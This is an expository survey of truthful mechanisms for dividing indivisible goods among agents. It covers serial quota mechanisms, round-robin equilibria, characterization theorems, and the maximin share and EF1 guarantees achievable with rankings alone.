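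### Round-robin when everyone is strategic

Even if agents manipulate round-robin, the result may still be fair at a pure Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only her own report. *Allocating Indivisible Goods to Strategic Agents* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2021) showed that round-robin always has at least one such equilibrium, and claimed that every one is EF1 with respect to the agents' true values.

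That claim turned out to be false for three or more agents. In October 2026, Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Fairness of Pure Nash Equilibria of Round-Robin*, published a counterexample with three agents and eight goods. Agents 1 and 3 value every good at 1. Agent 2 values a, b and c at 8 each, x, y and z at 5 each, and p and q at 2 each. The reports are:

| Agent | Reported ranking | Receives |
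|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, x, y, z, p, q | a, b, c |
| 2 | x, y, z, a, b, c, p, q | x, y, z |
| 3 | p, x, y, q, z, a, b, c | p, q |

Agent 1 gets three goods and agent 3 gets two whatever they report, so neither can gain by misreporting. Agent 2 gets a bundle she values at 15, and no other report would get her more. But she values agent 1's bundle at 24, and still at 16 after any one good is removed. This is more than 15, so the allocation is not EF1.

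Only agent 2 has misreported her preferences, since any ranking is honest for an agent who values all goods equally. An honest ranking would give her b, x and q, which are also worth 15 to her, and the allocation would be EF1. An equilibrium requires only that no agent has a strictly better report, so it can include a misreport that doesn't benefit the agent and makes the outcome less fair.

Weaker guarantees survive. Every equilibrium gives agent i at least half the value she places on agent j's bundle without its best good:

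v_i(A_i) ≥ ½ · (v_i(A_j) − max_{g in A_j} v_i(g)).

The factor of one half comes from comparing agent i's equilibrium report with one that ranks all of j's goods first, from best to worst. Amanatidis and colleagues show that if she switched to this report, each of these goods she obtained would have to make up for at most two of the goods j had before, not counting his best one. The switch would therefore bring her at least half the value of the rest. Her equilibrium report is a best reply, so it brings her at least as much. *Round-Robin Beyond Additive Agents* (2023) had proved the same factor for round-robin under a broader class of valuations, and the 2026 proof extends it to sequences whose order changes between rounds.

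Every equilibrium is also proportional up to one good, so an agent who falls short of her proportional share could reach it by adding one good from another agent's bundle. The best EF1 factor is unknown, but Amanatidis and colleagues construct equilibria that rule out anything above 2/3. These results assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, whereas in a serial quota mechanism each agent can submit an honest ranking without predicting anyone else's.

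### Neutral and non-bossy mechanisms

Serial quota mechanisms are neutral, meaning that the names of the goods make no difference, because they use only the positions of goods in the rankings. If all agents swap a and b in their rankings, whoever used to get a now gets b and vice versa, and nothing else changes.

A mechanism is non-bossy if an agent cannot change what others receive without changing her own bundle. Serial quota mechanisms are non-bossy. An agent's report cannot affect those who pick before her, and if changing it leaves her own bundle the same, later agents choose from the same goods and pick as before.

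With ties, non-bossiness gives the other agents less protection. An agent with a quota of 1 who values a and b equally can rank either first without changing the value she receives, even if the next agent badly wants b. The mechanism is still non-bossy in terms of bundles, because her choice changes her own bundle.

*On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency* gives simple mechanisms that have two of the three properties of truthfulness, neutrality and non-bossiness but lack the third:

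- An allocation fixed in advance is truthful and non-bossy, since reports have no effect, but it is not neutral.
- If agent 1 picks her own goods and her ranking also determines which goods everyone else gets, the mechanism is truthful and neutral but bossy. She can change the others' bundles by reordering the goods that she does not receive.
- If each agent in turn receives her quota of the goods she likes least, the mechanism is neutral and non-bossy, but everyone has a reason to lie.

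Round-robin is also neutral and non-bossy, but not truthful. The same paper proves that serial quota mechanisms are the only deterministic mechanisms with all three properties when agents are never indifferent between two bundles.

### Exchanges that the mechanism misses

An allocation is Pareto-efficient if no other allocation would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Serial quota mechanisms often produce allocations that are not Pareto-efficient. Suppose agent 1 picks one of three goods and agent 2 gets the other two. Agent 1 values the goods at 11, 10 and 10, and agent 2 values them at 10, 1 and 1. Agent 1 takes the first good and gets a value of 11, which leaves agent 2 with a value of 2. Both would be better off if they exchanged bundles, because agent 1 would have 20 and agent 2 would have 10.

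One cannot tell from the rankings that both would gain, because an agent with values 11, 4 and 4 could have submitted the same ranking as agent 1, and the exchange would leave her with 8 instead of 11.

Letting the agents trade afterwards would fix this allocation but give them a reason to pick dishonestly. Suppose agent 1 instead values the goods at 9, 10 and 10. Without trade, her best choice is the second or third good, worth 10. But if she expects to trade, she can take the first good, which agent 2 wants far more than she does, and exchange it for the other two, which are worth 20 to her together.

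When agents have strict preferences, a serial quota mechanism is Pareto-efficient exactly when it always allocates all the goods and every agent after the first has a quota of 0 or 1. To see why these quotas guarantee efficiency when values are additive, consider a reallocation that leaves no agent worse off. Agent 1 has her best q_1 goods, so she must still receive at least q_1 goods, and each agent with one good must still receive at least one. All the goods are allocated, so every agent's number of goods must stay the same. Agent 1 must then keep her bundle, agent 2 must keep the best of what agent 1 left, and so on down the order.

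The efficient quotas thus give any extra goods to the agent who already has first choice. If six identical goods go to three agents who each receive at least one, the first agent gets four and the others get one each. The unit-quota mechanism gives four goods to the last agent, who has had no choice. With three goods and two agents, it is the mechanism that missed the exchange above.

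## Which deterministic mechanisms are truthful and how fair they can be

Serial quota mechanisms are truthful, but so are some other mechanisms, which might be fairer. To find out, researchers have looked for characterizations, which are theorems that list every mechanism with certain properties. They can then check whether every mechanism on the list can treat someone badly.

### Theorems that assume efficiency

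Economists proved the earliest characterizations of truthful mechanisms, all for agents who are never indifferent. Lars-Gunnar Svensson studied agents who each receive one good, while Szilvia Pápai and John Hatfield allowed larger bundles but required Pareto efficiency. Moshe Babaioff and Noam Manaker Morag review these results in *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency*.

| Theorem | Preferences | Required besides truthfulness | Mechanisms that remain |
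|---|---|---|---|
| Svensson, 1999 | One good per agent | Neutral, non-bossy | Agents pick in a fixed order |
| Pápai, 2000 | More goods are always better than fewer | Neutral, non-bossy, efficient | Serial quota mechanisms |
| Pápai, 2000 | Extra goods never hurt | Neutral, non-bossy, efficient | Serial quota mechanisms with at most one good for each agent after the first |
| Hatfield, 2009 | Responsive, the same number of goods for everyone | Non-bossy, efficient | Agents pick in turn, and earlier picks may affect who goes next |

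A mechanism is neutral if the names of the goods don't matter, and non-bossy if no agent can change other agents' bundles without changing their own. If Hatfield's mechanisms must also be neutral, the order of the agents has to be fixed too.

Pápai's first theorem applies to agents who prefer any larger bundle to any smaller one, such as any three goods to any two. They would never trade a larger bundle for a smaller one, so any quotas that use up the goods are efficient. Pápai's second theorem also covers agents who would make such a trade, so fewer quotas are efficient.

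Hadi Hosseini and Kate Larson studied lexicographic preferences, under which an agent never gives up a good for any number of worse ones. *Strategyproof Quota Mechanisms for Multiple Assignment Problems* (2015) uses a weaker form of efficiency that compares an allocation only with others that allocate the same total number of goods. Serial quota mechanisms are again the only ones that meet the requirements.

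Assuming efficiency is awkward in fair division because it rules out compensating late pickers with extra goods. Theorems about broad classes of preferences also don't automatically cover additive values. Agents with additive values have fewer possible lies, so a mechanism might be truthful for them but not for every agent in the broader class.

### Two agents who divide everything

*Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2017) describes every truthful mechanism that divides all the goods between two agents with additive values, without assuming efficiency or neutrality. Non-bossiness holds automatically in this setting because each agent gets exactly the goods the other does not.

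Every such mechanism splits the goods into separate groups and combines two procedures, picking and exchanging. In the picking part, an agent chooses her favourite bundle from a fixed menu, and the other agent gets the rest of that group. For example, agent 1 might choose between {a, b}, {b, c} and {d}, while agent 2 chooses between e and f. A two-agent serial quota mechanism is the special case in which one agent's menu contains every bundle of a certain size.

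In the exchange part, each agent starts with some goods, and the mechanism carries out certain deals if both agents gain. Suppose agent 1 starts with a, b and c, agent 2 starts with d and e, and the only possible deal exchanges b and c for d. Agent 1 values b, c and d at 2, 3 and 7, and agent 2 values them at 6, 1 and 4. The deal raises agent 1's total value by 2 and agent 2's by 3, so it goes ahead. Neither agent can gain by lying, because a false report can only block a deal that would help that agent or let through one that would hurt it.

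No good can appear in two deals. Suppose agent 1 could exchange a for either d or e, and both exchanges would benefit both agents. The agents might disagree about which exchange was better, and each could then block the one she liked less by pretending that it would hurt her.

Truthfulness also depends on how a mechanism breaks ties. If it broke agent 1's ties to give agent 2 the least valuable leftovers, agent 2 would have a reason to misreport her values. The mechanisms remain truthful under simpler rules, such as always choosing the alphabetically first bundle.

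Some of these mechanisms need more than a ranking of the goods, because a ranking doesn't reveal whether agent 1 would gain from the deal. A truthful mechanism therefore doesn't have to be ordinal.

### Strong desire and control

The 2017 proof relies on two definitions. An agent strongly desires a set of goods S if she values each good in S above all the goods outside S combined. She controls S if she receives all of it whenever she strongly desires it, whatever the other agent reports.

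The Control Lemma states that if both agents strongly desire S and the mechanism gives all of S to agent 1, then agent 1 controls S and every subset of it. The proof changes one report at a time.

1. Let agent 2 change her report in any way. Agent 1 must still receive all of S. Otherwise the new report would bring agent 2 a good from S, and in the original situation, where she strongly desired S and got none of it, she would have gained by lying.
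2. Let agent 1's values change to any others under which she strongly desires S. She must still receive all of it, because she could otherwise obtain it by reporting her old values.
3. If she strongly desires only a smaller set T inside S, she could secure it by pretending to desire S. Honesty must therefore secure T as well.

The mechanism allocates every good, so when both agents strongly desire the same single good, one of them gets it. Each good therefore has an agent who controls it, and the mechanism determines which agent before anyone reports.

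This rules out any guarantee of approximate proportionality. Suppose there are 100 goods, and agent 1 controls good a. She values a at 100 and every other good at 1, while agent 2 values a at a million and every other good at 1. Agent 1 gets a, and agent 2 gets at most 99 out of a total of 1,000,099. Giving a to agent 2 and the rest to agent 1 would have given agent 1 a value of 99 out of 199, almost her proportional share.

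This example doesn't rule out a maximin share guarantee, because agent 2's MMS is only 99. But if agent 1 controls two goods, a and b, worth 100 each to her and a million each to agent 2, she gets both. Agent 2 then receives at most 98, compared with an MMS of 1,000,049. The allocation isn't EF1 either, because removing one of these goods from agent 1's bundle still leaves the other, which agent 2 values at a million.

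A truthful mechanism that guarantees even a small fraction of the MMS therefore cannot let anyone control a pair of goods. With three or more goods, only one type of mechanism remains. The organiser splits the goods into two groups, one of which may be empty. Agent 1 takes her favourite good from the first group, and agent 2 gets the rest of that group. Agent 2 then takes her favourite from the second group, and agent 1 gets the rest.

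Apart from unusual ways of breaking ties, these mechanisms use only rankings. In 2016, Amanatidis and colleagues noticed that every known truthful mechanism with an MMS guarantee was ordinal, and asked whether a mechanism could do better by using values. The characterization shows that using values does not help when two agents must divide all m items. The unit-quota mechanism achieves the best possible guarantee, 1/⌊m/2⌋ of the MMS, where ⌊m/2⌋ is m/2 rounded down. Even the worst split into groups guarantees 1/(m−1) of the MMS.

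With two agents and four goods, the organiser can achieve EF1 by splitting the goods into two pairs and assigning one pair to each agent. Each agent keeps the good she prefers from her pair and gives the other good to the other agent. If agent 1 keeps a and gives away b, she may envy agent 2, who holds b and another good, but removing that other good ends the envy because agent 1 prefers a to b.

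With five goods, no truthful mechanism that allocates every good is always EF1. Suppose agent 1 picks one good from {a, b, c}, agent 2 picks one from {d, e}, and the rest of each set goes to the other agent. Suppose also that agent 1 values e at 0 and every other good at 1. If agent 2 picks d, agent 1 gets a value of 1, while agent 2 gets three goods that agent 1 values at 1 each. The other splits give one agent a single good and the other agent four, which violates EF1 when all goods are equally valuable.

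### Any number of agents

The two-agent theorem doesn't extend to larger groups. With three agents, goods that would cause envy between the first two can go to the third, which is impossible when two agents must divide everything. There are also many more truthful mechanisms. Amanatidis and colleagues describe a family in which each agent picks a bundle from a menu, and her choice can determine which truthful mechanism divides the remaining goods among the other agents. Deals can involve three or more agents, and control of a good can be partial, so knowing who controls a good is less informative about the mechanism.

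Babaioff and Manaker Morag made the problem manageable by requiring neutrality and non-bossiness. In the two-agent case, neutrality alone reduces the list to serial quota mechanisms, at least when agents are never indifferent. Their theorem extends this result to any number of agents, without assuming efficiency, and even to mechanisms that may throw goods away:

A deterministic mechanism is truthful, neutral and non-bossy exactly when it is a serial quota mechanism.

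The theorem applies to any class of strict preferences over bundles that includes all lexicographic preferences and stays the same when the goods are renamed. Additive values without ties form such a class, because values like 8, 4, 2 and 1 produce lexicographic preferences.

The result holds even if agents report numerical values. Suppose an agent changes her numbers but not her order of the bundles. If her bundle changed, she would prefer either the old one or the new one, since she is never indifferent, and she could get it by lying when her true numbers give her the other. Truthfulness rules this out, so her bundle stays the same, and non-bossiness then keeps everyone else's bundle the same. Repeating this for each agent shows that the outcome depends only on how the agents order the bundles. The rest of the proof shows that it depends on only part of the information in those orders.

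### From lexicographic preferences to all others

The proof of the theorem starts from a monotonicity property. If an agent changes her report so that the bundle she is getting moves up in her order, with no new bundles above it, the allocation stays the same. Her own bundle doesn't change because the mechanism is truthful, and since it is also non-bossy, the other agents' bundles don't change either.

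The next step shows that, with lexicographic preferences, a mechanism that allocates every good must be efficient. An example with two agents and two goods is enough to illustrate the idea.

- Suppose agent 1 prefers y but gets x, and agent 2 prefers x but gets y.
- Swap the names of the goods in both rankings. Agent 1 now ranks x first and agent 2 ranks y first. By neutrality, the allocation must swap too, so agent 1 gets y and agent 2 gets x.
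- Let each agent move the good she now holds to the top of her ranking. By monotonicity, the allocation stays the same.
- Both agents are now reporting their original rankings, but agent 1 holds y instead of x. The mechanism would have to give two different answers to the same reports.

The same argument rules out longer trading cycles in which each agent gives one good to the next and is better off. When everyone's preferences are lexicographic, ruling out these cycles is enough to make the mechanism efficient. Babaioff and Manaker Morag then adapt Hatfield's arguments to show that, for such preferences, it must be a serial quota mechanism.

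The first step in extending this to other preferences is to show that the quotas remain the same. If we start from any reports and replace each agent's preferences with lexicographic ones that put the goods she received at the top, nobody's bundle changes, by monotonicity. The mechanism follows fixed quotas for lexicographic preferences, so every agent must also have received her quota under the original reports.

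A version of the Control Lemma then shows who picks what. The agent who goes first under lexicographic preferences, with a quota of q, controls every set of at most q goods. She must therefore always receive her best q goods, because otherwise she could obtain them by pretending to desire them strongly, and the mechanism would not be truthful. After she leaves, the rest of the mechanism is still truthful, neutral and non-bossy, so the same argument applies to the remaining agents.

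To handle mechanisms that leave some goods unallocated, the proof adds an imaginary agent who receives them. Her report has no effect, so she can go last in the order.

With three or more agents, the Control Lemma and the theorem both require all three properties. Round-robin lacks only truthfulness. A mechanism in which agent 2 picks second if agent 1 takes the piano, and agent 3 picks second otherwise, lacks only neutrality, because agent 1 can change the others' bundles in this way only by changing her own.

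A truthful mechanism can use numerical values if it doesn't have to be non-bossy. Suppose agent 1 always gets her favourite good, and agent 2 picks next if agent 1 values that good more than all the others combined. Otherwise agent 3 picks next. Nobody can gain by lying and the names of the goods don't matter, but agent 1's values affect what the others get. This does not make the allocation fairer, because her values give no information about what the other two want.

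### The best quotas in the worst case

Once serial quota mechanisms are the only candidates, the designer has only the quotas left to choose. The best choice for the MMS is the unit-quota mechanism, in which only the last agent can get more than one good. In 2016, Amanatidis and colleagues proved that for m ≥ n it guarantees every agent at least

1/⌊(m−n+2)/2⌋

of her MMS. To see why, take the agent in position k and the partition that defines her MMS. Earlier agents have removed k−1 goods, so at least n−k+1 of its n bundles are still complete. At most m−k+1 goods remain, so one of these bundles contains at most ⌊(m−k+1)/(n−k+1)⌋ goods. None of them is worth more than the good she picks. Her MMS is therefore at most ⌊(m−k+1)/(n−k+1)⌋ times the value she gets.

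The last agent does better. The n−1 goods taken before her leave at least one bundle complete, and she receives all of it, so she gets her full MMS. Among the others, the next-to-last agent has the weakest guarantee. With five agents and 1,000 goods, the guarantees are:

| Position | Goods received | Guaranteed fraction of the MMS |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1/200 |
| 2nd | 1 | 1/249 |
| 3rd | 1 | 1/332 |
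| 4th | 1 | 1/498 |
| 5th | 996 | 1 |

These fractions are exact. If the fourth agent values three goods at 498 each and the other 997 at 1 each, and the agents before her take the three valuable ones, she gets only 1/498 of her MMS. With two agents and 100 equally valuable goods, the first agent gets one good and the second gets 99. Each agent's MMS is the value of 50 goods, so the first gets only 1/50 of hers.

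Larger quotas would avoid this result when goods are equally valuable. With five agents and 1,000 equal goods, a quota of 200 each would give everyone her full MMS. But if the fifth agent values only five goods, at 1 each, her MMS is 1, and the first agent may take all five. The fifth agent can be left with nothing she values whenever the four before her take at least five goods in total.

The same argument works for any number of agents. If the first n−1 agents take n or more goods in total, the last agent may receive nothing of value despite having a positive MMS. An agent with a quota of zero receives nothing. So each of the first n−1 agents must have a quota of exactly one, and the last agent should get the rest.

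Combined with the characterization, this means that no truthful, neutral and non-bossy mechanism can guarantee more than 1/⌊(m−n+2)/2⌋ of the MMS when there are at least n+2 goods. This bound holds even if the mechanism can use numerical values and discard goods. If agents are honest, a simple algorithm that adds goods to a bag until someone accepts it guarantees half the MMS. Babaioff and Manaker Morag point out that this algorithm is also neutral and non-bossy, so the weaker guarantee comes from requiring truthfulness.

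Mechanisms do much better in the public rankings model, where agents can lie only about their numerical values. Round-robin and all other picking sequences are truthful in this model because they never use those values. Amanatidis and colleagues show that, for two agents, repeating the sequence 1, 2, 2 until the goods run out guarantees each agent two thirds of their MMS.

With two agents, four goods and public rankings, a truthful mechanism can give both agents their full maximin share (MMS). If their favourites differ, they pick in the order 1, 2, 2, 1. If they have the same favourite, agent 1 chooses between that good alone and her second and third choices together, and agent 2 gets the rest. With more goods, even when rankings are public, no truthful mechanism for two agents can guarantee more than 5/6 of the MMS with five goods, or more than 4/5 with six or more.

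### EF1 and the unsettled cases

EF1 requires even smaller quotas. If an agent picks two goods before someone else's turn, she may take the only two that the later agent values, who would then still envy her after one was removed. Every agent except the last can therefore have a quota of at most one. The last agent can take two goods if everyone else has one, because each earlier agent prefers her own good to either of those two. If the last agent took three, an earlier agent could still envy her after one was removed.

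A truthful, neutral and non-bossy mechanism that is always EF1 can therefore allocate at most n+1 goods when agents have no ties. With five agents and 1,000 goods, it leaves at least 994 unallocated. Round-robin allocates all 1,000 and achieves EF1 if every agent is honest.

Babaioff and Manaker Morag leave open whether similar limits hold for three or more agents without neutrality, even if the mechanism is non-bossy, and for neutral mechanisms that may be bossy. The two-agent result suggests that giving up neutrality might help a little. Two agents with four goods can achieve EF1 by splitting the goods into named pairs, whereas every serial quota mechanism that is always EF1 must leave at least one good unallocated. But if two agents must divide all the goods, they cannot get a better MMS guarantee than the unit-quota mechanism provides, with or without neutrality.

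A full characterization for agents with ties is also missing. The fairness limits still apply when ties are allowed, because a guarantee for all additive values must also hold for values without ties. The limits do not cover randomized mechanisms, which can spread the disadvantage of a bad position across the agents.

### Random values

The worst cases above involve agents with unusual values or goods that everyone likes equally. Amanatidis and colleagues (2016) also considered random values. They analysed a lottery that gives each good to an agent chosen uniformly at random. The lottery is trivially truthful because it ignores all reports.

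The model assumes that each agent's values for different goods are independent draws from the same distribution between 0 and 1, but different agents' values may be correlated. The mean of each agent's distribution must stay above some fixed positive number as the problem grows. Then, for any fraction ρ below 1 and enough goods, the probability that some agent receives less than ρ times her proportional share is at most of order n²/m, where n is the number of agents and m is the number of goods. Each agent gets about 1/n of the goods, so with many independent values, her bundle is likely to be worth close to 1/n of the total.

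The proportional share is at least as large as the MMS, so this lottery almost always meets a standard at least as strong as the MMS without asking agents about their preferences. But the assumptions exclude the agent who values only five of 1,000 goods if she still values only five as the number of goods grows, because her mean value per good then falls towards zero. The result also relies on randomness in the agents' values as well as in the lottery, so it guarantees nothing to an agent whose values happen to be unusual.

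### Choosing quotas for typical agents

An organiser who knows roughly what people want can choose quotas that work well on average. Bouveret, Gilbert and colleagues develop methods for doing this in *Constrained Serial Dictatorships Can Be Fair* (2025), where they call serial quota mechanisms "constrained serial dictatorships". They assume that all agents value their j-th choice at the same score s_j, and that rankings come from a known probability distribution. One of their goals is to maximise the smallest expected value among the agents.

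This is simplest when an agent's expected value depends only on how many goods she picks and how many are already gone. It does when rankings are independent and uniformly random, or when everyone has the same ranking. Let u(k, t) be the expected value of picking k goods after t have gone, and let F(i, t) be the best achievable minimum for agents i to n from that point on. Then

F(i, t) = max over k of min( u(k, t), F(i+1, t+k) ), with F(n, t) = u(m−t, t).

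A computer can find the quotas by working backwards from the last agent instead of trying every possible set, of which there are about 349 million with five agents and 300 goods. In *Thou Shalt not Pick all Items if Thou are First*, an earlier version of the same work, Bouveret, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) solved a case with 40 agents and 500 goods in just over a minute on a personal computer.

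A common choice is to give the favourite good a score of m, the next m−1, and so on down to 1. If rankings are independent and uniformly random, the expected value is then

u(k, t) = (m+1) · (k − k(k+1) / (2(m−t+1))).

The quotas that maximize the smallest expected value in three cases are:

| Agents | Goods | Quotas in picking order | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 38, 62 | 3,097 and 3,131 |
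| 3 | 7 | 2, 2, 3 | 13, 12 and 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 19, 18.3, 17.3 and 22 |

In the first row, all 100 goods together are worth 5,050 to each agent, so both expect more than 60 per cent of the total. They can both get more than half because they want different goods. If they had identical rankings, the best quotas would be 29 and 71, with values of 2,494 and 2,556, because the second agent would need more goods to make up for losing the ones both like best.

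Bouveret and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with five agents and 70 goods. As rankings became less alike, the early agents' quotas rose, the last agents' quotas fell, and everyone's expected value increased. In simulations with up to 300 goods and independent, uniformly random rankings, the agents' expected shares became more equal as the number of goods grew. The 2023 version proves that the differences between these shares vanish in the limit, both for evenly spaced scores and for scores that halve at each rank. When scores halve, an agent's first few choices account for nearly all her value, so early agents need only a few goods and the last agent receives almost all the goods.

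The unit-quota mechanism can be the best choice when scores fall steeply from one rank to the next. Suppose two agents rank five goods independently at random, with scores of 50, 10, 4, 2 and 1 from first to last. Quotas of 1 and 4 give the agents expected values of 50 and 53.6. Letting the first agent pick a second good would raise her expected value to 60 but reduce the second agent's to 40.2.

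The choice of goal also matters, because maximizing the sum of expected values can favour the agent who already goes first. With three agents, seven goods and evenly spaced scores, this goal leads to quotas of 3, 2 and 2, with expected values of 18, 11.2 and 8.

To see what realistic scores look like, Bouveret and colleagues asked 54 people to each rate 12 ice-cream flavours drawn at random from 62. The average score fell from 91.4 for a person's highest-rated flavour to 41 for the sixth and 5.3 for the last. Evenly spaced scores starting at 100 would have given the sixth flavour about 58, so real scores fell faster near the top. Some people's ratings also dropped much faster than others'.

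The survey also measured how far tastes agreed, on a scale from 0 for independent rankings to 1 for identical ones, and found 0.74. This is weak evidence of agreement, because independent tastes would have scored about 0.65 in this survey. The baseline is that high because, on average, only about two participants rated each pair of flavours, and a pair rated by only one counts as perfect agreement.

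Quotas chosen this way offer an individual agent no guarantee. With quotas of 38 and 62, the second agent expects slightly more than the first. But if she values only two of the 100 goods and both are among the first agent's 38 favourites, she gets 62 goods worth nothing to her.

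## The most that rankings alone can guarantee

The deterministic mechanisms above do badly because they have to be truthful. Rankings impose a separate limit, even when every agent is honest. Amanatidis and colleagues proved in 2016 that no algorithm that sees only rankings can guarantee every agent more than 1/H_n of her maximin share (MMS), where H_n is the harmonic number

H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

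H_n grows roughly like the natural logarithm of n, so the limit falls slowly. It is 2/3 for two agents, about 0.34 for ten and 0.19 for a hundred.

With two agents and four goods, an organiser who sees only rankings cannot guarantee both agents more than 2/3 of their MMS. Suppose both agents submit the same ranking, and call the one who receives the top good agent 1. If she gets nothing else, she may value all four goods equally, in which case her MMS is the value of two goods and she has only half of it. If she gets a second good, agent 2 has at most two of the other three. Agent 2 may value the goods at 3, 1, 1 and 1, so that her MMS is 3 and her bundle is worth at most 2.

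### The proof for any number of agents

Suppose an algorithm guarantees every agent a fraction α > 0 of her MMS, and all n agents submit the same ranking of m goods. The algorithm doesn't know the agents' values, so its allocation must meet this guarantee under every valuation consistent with the ranking. The proof uses a consistent valuation for each agent, chosen based on the goods she receives, that makes those goods worth little relative to her MMS.

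1. Each agent must receive exactly one of the top n goods. An agent who received none of them might value each of the top n goods at 1 and the rest at 0. Her MMS would be 1, and she would have nothing. Number the agents so that agent i's best good is good i.

2. Agent i has none of the i−1 goods ranked above good i. Suppose she values each of those at m and every other good at 1. Her best partition puts each large good in a bundle of its own and spreads the m−i+1 small goods evenly over the other n−i+1 bundles. Her MMS is therefore ⌊(m−i+1)/(n−i+1)⌋. All the goods she receives are small, so she needs at least α times this number of them.

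3. There are only m goods, so the agents' needs cannot add up to more than m:

α · Σ_i ⌊(m−i+1)/(n−i+1)⌋ ≤ m.

Rounding down lowers each term by less than 1, and (m−i+1)/(n−i+1) − 1 equals (m−n)/(n−i+1). Summing over all agents gives

α ≤ m / ((m−n) · H_n).

As m grows, the right-hand side approaches 1/H_n. A guarantee that holds for every number of goods cannot be higher than that.

With five agents and 1,000 goods, the agents might need 200, 249, 332, 498 and 996 goods to reach their full MMS. These add up to 2,275 goods, so the algorithm cannot guarantee every agent more than 1,000/2,275, or about 44 per cent, of her MMS. With n agents and at most n+1 goods, however, the unit-quota mechanism gives every agent her full MMS.

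### Exact limits for two and three agents

For two agents, H_2 is 3/2 and the limit is 2/3. Repeating the picking sequence 1, 2, 2 needs only rankings and reaches this limit, so 2/3 is the best possible guarantee for two honest agents.

For three agents, 1/H_3 is 6/11, or about 0.545, but Amanatidis and colleagues lower the limit to 1/2 by using the indivisibility of goods. With six goods, the awkward valuations give the three agents an MMS of 2, 2 and 4 small goods. If α is even slightly above 1/2, agents 1 and 2 each need more than one good, so at least two, and agent 3 needs more than two, so at least three. That requires at least seven goods, but there are only six.

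The repeated sequence 1, 2, 3, 3 guarantees each of three agents half her MMS, so this limit is also exact. More generally, repeating the order 1, 2, …, n−1, n, n until the goods run out guarantees each of n agents 2/(n+1) of her MMS. At agent i's first turn, the remaining goods are worth at least n−i+1 times her MMS to her. Every agent except n picks once in every n+1 turns, so she gets at least 1/(n+1) of that value, which is at least 2/(n+1) of her MMS because n−i+1 is at least 2. For agent n, the remaining goods may be worth only her MMS, but she picks twice in every n+1 turns, so she also gets at least 2/(n+1) of it.

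### What a lottery can and cannot improve

A lottery cannot beat the 1/H_n limit if the guarantee has to hold ex post, meaning in every outcome that can be drawn. The algorithm chooses the possible outcomes without knowing the values, so we can choose valuations that make any one of them unfair.

Suppose two agents rank four goods identically, and a coin toss decides who gets the first and fourth goods and who gets the second and third. An agent who values the goods at 3, 1, 1 and 1 receives a value of 4 or 2 with equal probability. Her expected value is 3, which is both her MMS and her proportional share, but if she loses the toss she receives only 2/3 of that share.

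Fairness ex ante, or in expectation before the draw, is much easier to achieve. If each agent receives each good with probability 1/n, her expected value is v(M)/n, her full proportional share. The organiser needs no rankings or other information for this. Giving everything to an agent chosen at random is enough, though it leaves all the others with nothing. There are better ways to coordinate the draws, but Babaioff and colleagues show that with these probabilities none can guarantee more than 1/n of the MMS ex post.

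If agents are honest, the organiser can combine ex ante and ex post fairness by assigning the agents at random to the positions in a picking sequence. Halpern and Shah give a short proof that this secures the proportional share ex ante. An agent has the j-th turn with probability 1/n, and when she does, at least one of her top j goods is still there. The j-th turn therefore adds at least 1/n of her value for her j-th favourite good to her expected total, which is at least v(M)/n over all m turns. The random assignment doesn't change the fraction of the MMS that the sequence guarantees ex post, since that guarantee holds for every position.

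Random positions also improve the total value. Halpern and Shah scale each agent's values to add up to 1 and compare the total value the agents receive with the highest possible total. A deterministic algorithm that uses only rankings and guarantees any positive fraction of the MMS may achieve only about 1/n² of the highest total. A picking sequence with random positions achieves at least 1/n of it in expectation. No ranking-based algorithm can guarantee more than 1/n, even without a fairness requirement.

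### Why equal turns are not enough

The impossibility proof also suggests how to distribute the turns. Agent 1 needs at most about αm/n goods, while agent n may need about αm, because the others may have taken all the goods that are large for her. If every agent gets the same number of turns, agent n gets only about m/n goods, which may be worth little more than 1/n of her MMS.

Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2025), in *Comparing the Fairness of Recursively Balanced Picking Sequences*, calculated the exact guarantees for sequences in which every agent picks once per round. Round-robin guarantees 1/n when there are at least 2n goods. Harvard Business School allocates courses by reversing the order every other round, which also guarantees 1/n once there are at least 3n−1 goods, although it seems fairer. The best choice is to let the agent who picks last in the first round pick first in every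 later round. With five agents, this raises the guarantee from 1/5 to 1/3 when there are ten goods, but only to 0.2008 when there are 1,000.

Celine and colleagues show that only balanced picking sequences always achieve envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), so giving agents unequal numbers of turns loses this guarantee. A similar limit applies to other ranking-based algorithms. Halpern and Shah prove that when all agents submit the same ranking, an allocation can be EF1 under every consistent valuation only if the agents' numbers of goods differ by at most one. Agent n then receives at most ⌈m/n⌉ goods, but may need m−n+1 to get her full MMS. With many goods, an algorithm that uses only rankings therefore cannot guarantee both EF1 and much more than 1/n of the MMS.

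### Giving each agent deadlines

Halpern and Shah construct a picking sequence that guarantees 1/(2H_n) of the MMS, half the theoretical limit. They set deadlines for each agent's turns, and agents who start later pick more often.

Suppose agent i has her first turn at position i. At most i−1 goods are gone, so she gets a good she values at least as much as her i-th favourite. Let R be the total value to her of her i-th favourite and all the goods she ranks below it. Her MMS is at most R/(n−i+1), because at least n−i+1 of the bundles in any partition contain none of her top i−1 goods. She therefore gets at least a fraction α of her MMS if she receives α/(n−i+1) of R. One turn in every (n−i+1)/α turns achieves this, since each good she picks is worth at least as much to her as any good whose rank in her order falls between the number of that turn and the number of her next.

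Together, the agents would need a share of all turns equal to

α · (1/n + 1/(n−1) + … + 1) = α · H_n.

This is the same sum as in the impossibility proof, and it suggests that α could be as high as 1/H_n. But the agents' first turns fill the first n positions, so we set α to 1/(2H_n), which means that later deadlines require only half of all turns. Up to any position d there are then n first turns and at most d/2 later deadlines, which fit into d positions if d is at least 2n. A finer count shows that they also fit when d is between n and 2n.

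The algorithm works as follows:

- For each agent i, set deadlines at position i and at positions i + ⌊j · 2H_n · (n−i+1)⌋ for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to m.
- Sort all the deadlines from earliest to latest and assign the turns in that order. This greedy method meets every deadline whenever some schedule can.
- Give any turns that are left over to anyone.

With three agents and 12 goods, 2H_3 is 11/3, and the deadlines are:

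| Agent | First turn | Later deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 6, 10 |

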